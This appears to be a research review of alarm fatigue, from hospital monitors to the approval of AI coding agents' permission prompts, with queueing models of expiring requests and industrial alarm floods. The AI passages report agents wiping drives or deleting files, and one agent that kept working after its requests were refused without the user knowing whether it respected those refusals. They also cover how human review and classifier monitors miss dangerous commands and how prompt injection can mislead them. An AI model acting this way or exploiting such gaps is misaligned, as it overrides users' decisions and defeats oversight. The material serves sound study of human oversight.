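A slow response is weaker evidence of inattention when the alarm was short. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used cameras to monitor the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted 6 seconds or less. Many must have stopped before a nurse could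 reach the room.

Each additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds of a nurse responding by about 15%. Nurses were more likely to answer an alarm for a slow heartbeat than one for low oxygen, and much less likely to answer one from a ventilator. They also came faster for unstable babies than for babies with chronic illnesses.

Joshi and colleagues surveyed the unit's nurses, and 56 replied. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. Nurses usually checked their handheld device first and considered what they knew about the baby. In general, they did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle, which makes overload a less likely reason for the low response rate. A nurse who checked the device and decided to wait also counts as not having responded under the 90-second rule. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic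 Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) similarly concludes that nurses use clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. Few responses in that study led to a clinical intervention.

More recently, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals over two months. About 340,000 were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after a median of 132 seconds.

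Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, but the delay mostly affected the less severe ones. Johansson and colleagues estimate that another 100 alarms an hour is associated with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. This is consistent with busy staff dealing with urgent alarms first and letting the others wait.

Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false, so they could not test whether false alarms caused the delay. They also did not measure how many alarms each nurse heard. Staffing rose and fell with the number of alarms, so the load on each nurse may have changed less than the total number did. Staff can also confirm an alarm without properly assessing the patient.

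In their interviews with 20 staff members, almost everyone thought that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One doctor said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might leave an alarm because they assumed it was someone else's problem. An alarm may therefore go unanswered even when nobody present is tired of alarms, a possibility that experiments with one person and one detector cannot capture. Other staff described a cry-wolf effect but disagreed about whether it slowed responses to severe alarms.

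### Doctors and on-screen reminders

Researchers can study far more decisions with software records than with video. Ancker and colleagues tested their two mechanisms, cognitive overload and desensitization, on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

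Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder and to about 10% with two.

The acceptance rate could have fallen even if clinicians paid no less attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, one more reminder would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). Extra reminders would then use up clinicians' time without much reducing the number they accept. That is still a problem if clinicians skip the important ones.

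Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to review by hand, so they treated repeats as probably uninformative. A patient who declined a flu vaccine in October may well decline it again in November, so a clinician may dismiss the second reminder with no less care than the first.

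Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured workload as the number of visits or patients per year. A clinician who works one very busy day a week has few visits per year and would count as having a low workload. The result is therefore weak evidence about time pressure during a visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with a simple overload account. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs, explains this.

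To look for desensitization, researchers followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only one did, a reminder for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months before falling, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

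Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard with a different result. In that study, researchers used alerts to ask doctors to help recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Such alerts mainly serve the researchers running the trial, so doctors may have had less reason to keep answering. The clinicians in New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure may have hidden further desensitization. Someone already used to reminders may never give a new one the early burst of attention that the test is meant to detect.

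Other studies they cite also have conflicting results. An influential review of drug warnings found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, and a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues found none either. But a trial of public health messages found that each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

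### Cause and effect without random assignment

In the laboratory, researchers choose who gets the false alarms, so a difference in responses must come from the alarms or from chance. In a hospital, the patients with the most alarms differ from the others in many ways. They may be sicker, which gives nurses more reason to come quickly and would hide a cry-wolf effect. Or they may be restless children whose movements set off the monitor. Nurses have less reason to hurry in that case, and their slower responses would look like a cry-wolf effect.

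Slow responses can also cause more alarms. If no one reattaches a loose sensor or changes a badly chosen limit, the monitor keeps sounding, as it did for the patient in San Francisco with 211 alarms an hour. Alarm counts and response times will then rise together even if the alarms have no effect on anyone's attention. Counting only earlier alarms, as Bonafide and colleagues did, does not fully solve this, because a nurse who was slow in the first two hours may have been slow in the third for the same reason.

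Bonafide's group filmed many of the same nurses more than once for the second study, because comparing the same nurse at different times removes stable differences in skill and temperament. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, which does not show whether a given clinician becomes less responsive on a day with more reminders. Clinicians with many reminders per visit may have had patients who were harder to help.

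Observation is still the best way to find out how many alerts people receive, how many are false and how long people take to respond. It can also count against a general claim, such as that every new reminder quickly loses its effect. Most of the six reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed did not show that early decline. Showing that false alerts cause delays on a ward would take an experiment. A hospital could, for example, randomly choose which monitors use stricter alarm limits and compare how staff respond to the alarms that both groups still produce.

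### Air traffic controllers and security analysts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed records of 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that responses at those centres were slower. A higher false alert rate should lead to more unanswered alerts even if controllers judge every alert correctly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

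These conditions are much more favourable than those on a ward. More than half of the alerts were true, and controllers already had the aircraft on their screens, so checking an alert took little effort. In the student experiments, too, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. The result is therefore a poor guide to queues where 1% of alerts are true and each check takes several minutes.

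Security analysts work through queues of alerts from software that looks for signs of an attack on an organisation's computers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the quality of these alerts. The practitioners described very high false alarm rates and a lot of manual checking. Because the study relies on their accounts, the 99% in its title is not a measured rate, and the study cannot show how often analysts miss real attacks.

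The interviews help explain what analysts mean by a false alert. Alahmadi and colleagues found that many of the alerts people complained about were technically correct, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. For example, an administrator who scans the network for faults may look just like an intruder searching for a way in. Ruling out such an alert requires information that the administrator had permission, which better detection of scans would not provide.

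## How carefully do people review requests from AI agents?

A coding agent pauses while a permission request is open, so the operator has a reason to approve quickly whether or not the action is safe. Most research on how people handle these requests dates from 2026, and some of the most important figures come from a company that sells such an agent.

### How one task produces dozens of requests

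An AI model only produces text, so a coding agent needs a second program, called the harness, to carry out the model's instructions. If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model might first write an instruction to open a file. The harness opens the file and returns its contents, the model writes its next instruction, and so on until the task is done. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a session can run to hundreds of these rounds, and the harness may stop to ask the user for approval before carrying out an instruction.

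Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that they differ in when they ask the user for permission. Claude Code asks before its file-editing tools change anything in the project folder, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes such changes without asking. Shell commands are harder to sort because they can start any program on the computer, and the harness cannot predict what that program will do. Most harnesses compare the text of the command with a list of patterns, some of which trigger a prompt. Some harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files. If a command fails there, they ask the user whether to run it again outside the sandbox.

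An agent that edits six files and runs the tests after each edit could produce twelve approval requests in a few minutes. Anthropic writes that its prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93% in March. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or different people may have been using it. The August article does not give the number of users or prompts behind its figure.

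Careful users would also approve most requests, so Anthropic's better argument compares these approvals with how users respond to plans. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they are evidently willing to say no to the agent.

But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and once the user has accepted it, the commands that carry it out have in a sense already been reviewed once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the more common problems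 would already be visible in a plan. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show how many more commands they should have rejected.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic presented some to 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

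Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that checks actions in auto mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

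| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a sample this large, chance could move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points in either direction. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed were also the ones that looked least dangerous to people.

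Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the late commands probably weren't harder to recognise. The drop could come from habituation, or from testers reasonably expecting, after 50 harmless prompts, that the next one would be harmless too.

A third possibility is that no tester's attention fell. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say how it chose that command's position. Suppose 17% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none, however long they work. Readers are slower, so fewer of them get through 50 prompts in a session, and they might make up only 5% of the testers who do. This would produce the published blocking rates. Choosing the position at random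 would reduce the problem, but some of it would remain if slow testers ended their sessions before their dangerous prompt was due.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers had little to lose if a command wiped their test environment, so approving it unread may have been reasonable for them under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the same computer has a much stronger reason to look. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

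It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, which matters because a reviewer who cannot read them is likely to miss a dangerous one even when checking carefully. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes them as developers.

Anthropic published these results in the article that announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in a low figure for people and a high one for the classifier. The article does not include the commands or the rates at which the testers and the classifier blocked harmless ones. The missing rates limit the comparison, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did better in a comparison of flagged real sessions, but that comparison has selection problems of its own.

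Outsiders have added little so far, and no fuller report or replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figures. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He asks for independent confirmation mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

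Even so, the catch rate is so low that only a very large error in it would change the conclusion. If developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them. The experiment is weaker evidence about deliberate reviews of a few important changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that real customers use).

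### When people expect a bad request

People catch far more bad requests when these are common and they know to look for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer.

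About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking too many safe commands. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The screen described every action in plain language. The group blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

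The 34 people's answers varied a lot with the action. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Those who allowed the call may simply have welcomed it. Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68% of the other requests.

| Study | Bad requests among those shown | Share of bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
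| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Yan, group that decided every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters, all threats | About 34% | About 66% |
| Wauters, obviously destructive commands | Not reported separately | 88.3% |

This pattern resembles the low-prevalence effect in visual search, but the studies differ in many other ways, so prevalence may explain only part of the gap. Wauters's players chose to play a security game, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Yan's participants judged whether an action was wanted rather than whether a command was dangerous.

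The contrast between 88.3% and 13.6% is still informative because both figures concern commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. Many people can evidently recognise such commands when they are looking for them. It seems likely that most of Anthropic's testers didn't read the prompt properly, and that fewer read it but misjudged it.

### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys cover people who use agents in their jobs, but they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with respondents able to choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider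 a likely underestimate because it is self-reported.

The interviews suggest why. One practitioner said reading and approving each request was exhausting. Another said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A fourth, under a three-hour deadline, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

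Practitioners also save their attention for particular requests, as the nurses in the video studies did for particular alarms. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Someone who did this well could approve nearly everything at a glance and still stop the dangerous commands. Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that people do it well, because even someone skimming should notice a clearly dangerous command in the middle of routine work.

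Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was lower for each individual type, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions this way, because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

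Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't report knowing of one. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

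These are associations among volunteers, and neither survey observed what people did at their screens. Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 submissions that were completed too quickly, which was sensible but may have removed some of the people most likely to click through a prompt.

Developers who habitually inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Many permission prompts don't include anything similar.

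### Prompts that nobody could judge

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused their access to files. In 158, the agent did confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or deleting personal documents. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. The researchers traced each report to failures of the model, the harness or the user's review. Many had more than one cause, and user review played a part in 105.

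In 80 of those 105 reports, the approval was automatic. Some users switch off the prompts, and Zhong and colleagues argue that they accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports are therefore a poor measure of how carefully people read requests, but they do show that asking too often can lead users to switch off the prompts.

In 31 reports, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user enough to decide. The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports are counted in both. Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for users who approved a clear prompt without reading it, so their counts cannot show how common that is. People are also more likely to write about a disaster than about a prompt that prevented one.

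Some of the uninformative prompts are merely hard to read. In one example, the user asks Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt shows a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file for the old and new words. With a little patience, a programmer could work out what the script does.

Some approval prompts leave out information the reviewer needs. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in setup.py, but the prompt doesn't show that code. The usual command for building a project can also run code from a malicious package that the project depends on, and that code might read the user's private login keys. An operator could inspect the file or the packages, but that would take minutes or hours instead of seconds, and few people would do it for a command they see every day.

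Willison gives a similar example, in which a package's instructions require the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the tool could secretly send out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against this, so the difficulty is not limited to human reviewers.

Wauters's game suggests that reviewers both overlook obvious threats and fail to recognize subtler ones. Players missed about one in nine obviously destructive commands but a third of all threats, so they must have missed the less obvious ones more often, even though they were looking for them. Time pressure probably accounts for some of those misses. More attention would help reviewers catch plainly dangerous commands, but they would need a more informative prompt to catch commands whose effects are hidden.

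Even after carefully refusing a request, an operator may be unsure what the agent did next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

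## Why do important requests expire even when the operator never stops working?

Even a careful operator can leave many requests unanswered. Several agents working at once may produce requests faster than anyone can read them, and if each request has a time limit, some will expire however hard the operator works. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets us estimate how many will expire and how much answering them in a different order would protect the important ones.

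### The most that one person can answer

Suppose 30 requests arrive every hour and each takes the operator 3 minutes. The operator can answer at most 20 an hour, so the other ten, a third of the total, must go unanswered. Write *λ* for the number of requests arriving per hour and *μ* for the number the operator can handle per hour. When *λ* is larger than *μ*, the share left unanswered is at least

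1 − *μ* / *λ* = 1 − 20/30 ≈ 33%.

This minimum applies whatever order the operator works in. Giving each request more time before it expires does not lower it either, because the extra time only lengthens the queue and delays the expiries.

If requests arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly 3 minutes, an operator could answer up to 20 an hour without letting any expire. But real requests sometimes arrive close together, and some expire while the operator is busy with the first. A later quiet spell doesn't help, because the operator can't answer requests that have already expired.

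### Adding chance to the model

The Erlang-A model takes this irregularity into account. *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* (Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman, 2002) applied it to callers who hang up before anyone answers, whom the usual staffing models ignored. A request that expires in a queue is mathematically the same as such a caller.

*Transient analysis of the Erlang A model* (Knessl and van Leeuwaarden, 2014) assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. The time a request takes to handle and the time it can wait before expiring both vary at random, each following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. A request can expire only before the operator starts on it. In the example here, a single operator is always present and takes the next request immediately.

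Let the average waiting limit be 10 minutes, so that each waiting request expires at a rate *θ* of 6 an hour. If there are *n* requests in the system, the operator is handling one and *n* − 1 are waiting. The number in the system therefore rises at rate *λ* and falls at rate *μ* + (*n* − 1)*θ*. Over a long period, it must rise from *n* − 1 to *n* as often as it falls back. If *P*ₙ is the share of time with *n* requests in the system, then

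*P*ₙ = *P*ₙ₋₁ × *λ* / (*μ* + (*n* − 1)*θ*).

With 30 requests an hour, *P*₁ is 30/20 = 1.5 times *P*₀, *P*₂ is 30/26 times *P*₁, *P*₃ is 30/32 times *P*₂, and so on. The shares add up to about 9.05 times *P*₀. This total must equal 1, so *P*₀ is about 0.111. The operator is therefore busy 88.9% of the time and answers 20 × 0.889 = 17.8 requests an hour. The other 12.2, or 41%, expire.

The operator is idle for six to seven minutes an hour, even though requests arrive 50% faster than one person can handle them. The queue is empty during those minutes because every earlier request has been answered or has expired.

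The same calculation gives the other figures for random limits in the table below. Many programs use a fixed time limit instead, which requires a slightly different formula, so the table shows both.

| Requests per hour | Minimum share unanswered | Random limits averaging 10 min | Fixed limit of 10 min | Random limits averaging 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 0% | 27% | 19% | 14% |
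| 30 | 33% | 41% | 36% | 34% |

More requests expire under random time limits than under a fixed limit with the same average, because over a quarter of the random limits are shorter than 3 minutes. Random limits suit requests that depend on outside events, such as a price offer that may lapse at any moment.

Longer limits help most when the operator has time to spare. At 10 requests an hour, raising the average limit from 10 minutes to 60 cuts expiries from 13% to 4%. At 30 an hour, it cuts them only from 41% to 34%, because the operator can answer at most two-thirds of the requests, whatever the limit.

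### Putting important requests first

Suppose one request in ten is important, meaning that leaving it unanswered could have serious consequences. At 30 requests an hour, three are important and 27 are routine. Under first come, first served, importance doesn't affect the wait, so 41% of the important requests also expire, or more than one an hour.

The operator could instead take important requests first. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) describes two versions of this rule in models of hospitals. In one, an urgent patient interrupts a less urgent patient's treatment. In the other, the urgent patient goes to the front of the queue but waits for the current treatment to finish.

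If the operator finishes the current request before turning to an important one, 22% of important requests expire. The operator is busy when 89% of important requests arrive. The current request then takes another 3 minutes on average, and the important one has a 23% chance of expiring first (6/26, the expiry rate divided by the sum of the expiry and completion rates). So about 21% of important requests expire during the current request, and occasional waits behind another important request account for the rest.

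If the operator drops routine work as soon as an important request arrives, important requests wait only for other important requests. The formula then applies with *λ* equal to 3, and only 4% of important requests expire.

Another option is to halve the routine requests and keep first come, first served. Arrivals then fall to 16.5 an hour, and 22% of all requests expire, including 22% of the important ones. This matches the result of putting important requests first without interruption, but only when waiting limits are random:

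| Arrangement | Important requests that expire, random limits averaging 10 min | Important requests that expire, fixed limit of 10 min |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 41% | 36% |
| Important first, after finishing current request | 22% | About 5% |
| Important first, interrupting current request | 4% | Under 1% |
| Half the routine requests, first come, first served | 22% | 13% |

When requests expire after a fixed 10 minutes, an important request can nearly always wait for the operator to finish one routine request. So putting important requests first works much better than halving the number of routine ones, even if the operator never interrupts a routine request to handle an important one.

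But priority does not give the operator more time. With random limits, 41% of all requests still expire under either version, and the share of routine requests that expire rises from 41% to 43% without interruption or 45% with it. In the model, an interrupted operator can return to the earlier request without losing time, so in practice interruption probably causes more requests to expire than these figures show.

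### Recognising importance on arrival

Priority can help only if the system recognises an important request before the operator reads it. If the system recognises only half of them, the other half wait with the routine requests. About 22% of all important requests then expire instead of 4%, even if the recognised ones interrupt routine work.

Calling too many requests important also makes the rule less effective. *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, cites a recommendation that 5% of alarms in industrial plants should have high priority, but gives the actual figure as 35%. The note repeats the same figure for every industry it covers, so it is probably a rough estimate. If 35% of the requests in the example had priority, including all the important ones, about 14% of the important requests would expire even with interruption.

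An attacker may also try to make a harmful request look routine. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that a language model judging a request's risk may read the same malicious text as the agent and be misled by it. AWS therefore recommends fixed rules as the main way to sort requests by risk, with a model's assessment as an optional addition.

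### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that requests arrive independently, but one event can cause many at once. Suppose ten requests arrive together at the start of an hour, each takes 3 minutes, and each expires unless the operator starts it within 10. The operator can start four of them, at 0, 3, 6 and 9 minutes, and works for only 12 minutes of the hour. The other six expire. The average is still 10 requests an hour, but 60% are lost, compared with 5% when they arrive independently.

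Operators also take breaks and attend to other duties. Azriel, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Erlang-S*, note that classical queueing theory has mostly assumed that staff are available, and they propose a model in which people become available and unavailable over time. Even short absences matter when requests expire quickly. If an operator is away for half an hour and requests expire after 10 minutes, everything that arrived in the first 20 minutes will have expired when the operator returns. With one such absence every hour, at least a third of the requests would expire at any arrival rate.

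Operators who are present may not follow the intended order. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who could choose which scan to read next. The doctors grouped similar scans and put those they expected to finish quickly first. They departed from the given order more as they gained experience. Because scans reached the doctors' queues at random, Ibanez and colleagues could estimate how reordering affected productivity. They found that it lowered productivity, especially when doctors put the quickest scans first. The loss was smaller for more experienced doctors.

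This study measured productivity, not expired requests, but the same habit could be dangerous in a queue with a time limit. Suppose a difficult request takes nine minutes to read and a new two-minute request arrives every two minutes. An operator who always picks the quickest item will never open the difficult one, and it will expire. Important requests may be especially likely to expire this way if they take longer to understand.

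Handling times may also vary more than the model assumes. *Queue & AI* (2026) analyses teams whose members check answers drafted by an AI system, and finds that this help can reduce the average time a person spends on a task but increase the average wait. This can happen when most tasks become quick but a few become very slow. For example, if tasks arrive at random at an average of 15 an hour, never expire and take exactly 3 minutes each, the average wait is 4.5 minutes. If 90% of them take 1 minute and 10% take 20 minutes, the average task takes only 2.9 minutes, but the average wait rises to almost 19 minutes because many requests get stuck behind each slow one.

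Finally, the operator in the model works the same way at every load. Real people who have seen many false alerts may begin to ignore them, and busy people may hurry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person asked to approve 500 actions a day will review each one less carefully than a person asked to approve five. Its results come from modelling, not experiments on people, so they do not show how fast reviewers tire.

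Ignoring some requests gives the operator more time to answer the rest. If the operator in the example ignored a random quarter of the 30 requests, the unanswered share would rise only from 41% to 48%. If the operator ignored only routine requests, fewer important ones would expire. If the operator instead answered every request they could but spent 1 minute on each rather than 3, only about 7% would expire, but the operator might miss more of the harmful ones.

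### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Industrial control rooms had this problem long before AI agents. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE, the British safety regulator, investigated. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes because it made the operators' response less effective. The regulator's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

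That is 25 alarms a minute. If each operator had worked alone and spent only 10 seconds on each alarm, the two could have dealt with at most 132 in that time, leaving more than half untouched. Ten seconds is far too short to diagnose a fault in a refinery. A plant alarm becomes useless once it is too late to prevent the damage, so the same arithmetic applies even though the alarm does not usually expire on a timer.

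The alarms were only one of several failures. HSE also found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no adequate overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to notice the problem, but the valve reading would still have been wrong.

For years before the 1998 gas plant explosions that killed two people at Longford, Australia, operators had worked with a heavy stream of alarms. According to the Energy Institute, they received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and routinely ignored them. The institute writes that operators facing as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. The standard queue model is too optimistic for a flood of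 alarms because operators who abandon the list stop answering alarms altogether.

### How many alarms are manageable?

After such accidents, industry bodies set targets for alarm rates. The best-known are in EEMUA 191, a guide by a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in process plants. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together:

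| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes, per operator console | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Not given |

A flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in 10 minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. These figures predate the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, published in November 2024.

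According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm every 10 minutes because an operator needs that long to assess the situation, act and see the plant recover. If the operator could do nothing else during those 10 minutes, alarms at this rate would take up all of their time. If the alarms also arrived at random and expired after waiting 10 minutes, about a third of them would expire. The target makes more sense if the operator can deal with another alarm while waiting for the plant to respond.

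For an operator who needs 3 minutes per request, six requests an hour would be comfortable. About 2% would expire under a fixed limit of 10 minutes and 7% under random limits with the same average. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, 12 an hour is the highest long-term rate these publications consider manageable. At that rate, about 7% would expire under the fixed limit and 16% under random limits. The 30 requests an hour used above equal five every 10 minutes, far above the threshold for poor performance.

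The targets rest on little experimental evidence. A copy of the same article hosted by Emerson, which sells control systems, says they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, and calls for more research on operators to check the targets. They are reasonable warning signs for a control room, but nobody seems to have tested whether they suit a person approving an agent's commands, who may need 10 seconds for one request and an hour for the next.

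Averages hide much of the trouble in real plants. The Energy Institute compares typical rates with EEMUA's recommendations:

| | Average alarms per 10 minutes | Peak alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 1 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 6 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 9 | 180 |
| Power | 8 | 350 |
| Other | 5 | 180 |

Peak alarm rates are between 20 and about 44 times the averages. An operator who copes with the average rate will still miss most alarms at the peak, which is usually when the plant is in trouble and the alarms matter most. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly says that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets.

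### Who bears the cost of an expired request?

Once a request has expired, the default decides what happens next. Each default puts the cost on different people.

| Default | If the action was harmless | If the action was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The person who wanted it loses time or work | The harm is prevented |
| Proceed | Nobody loses anything | The people affected bear the harm |
| Keep waiting | The person who wanted it is delayed | The harm is put off until someone answers |
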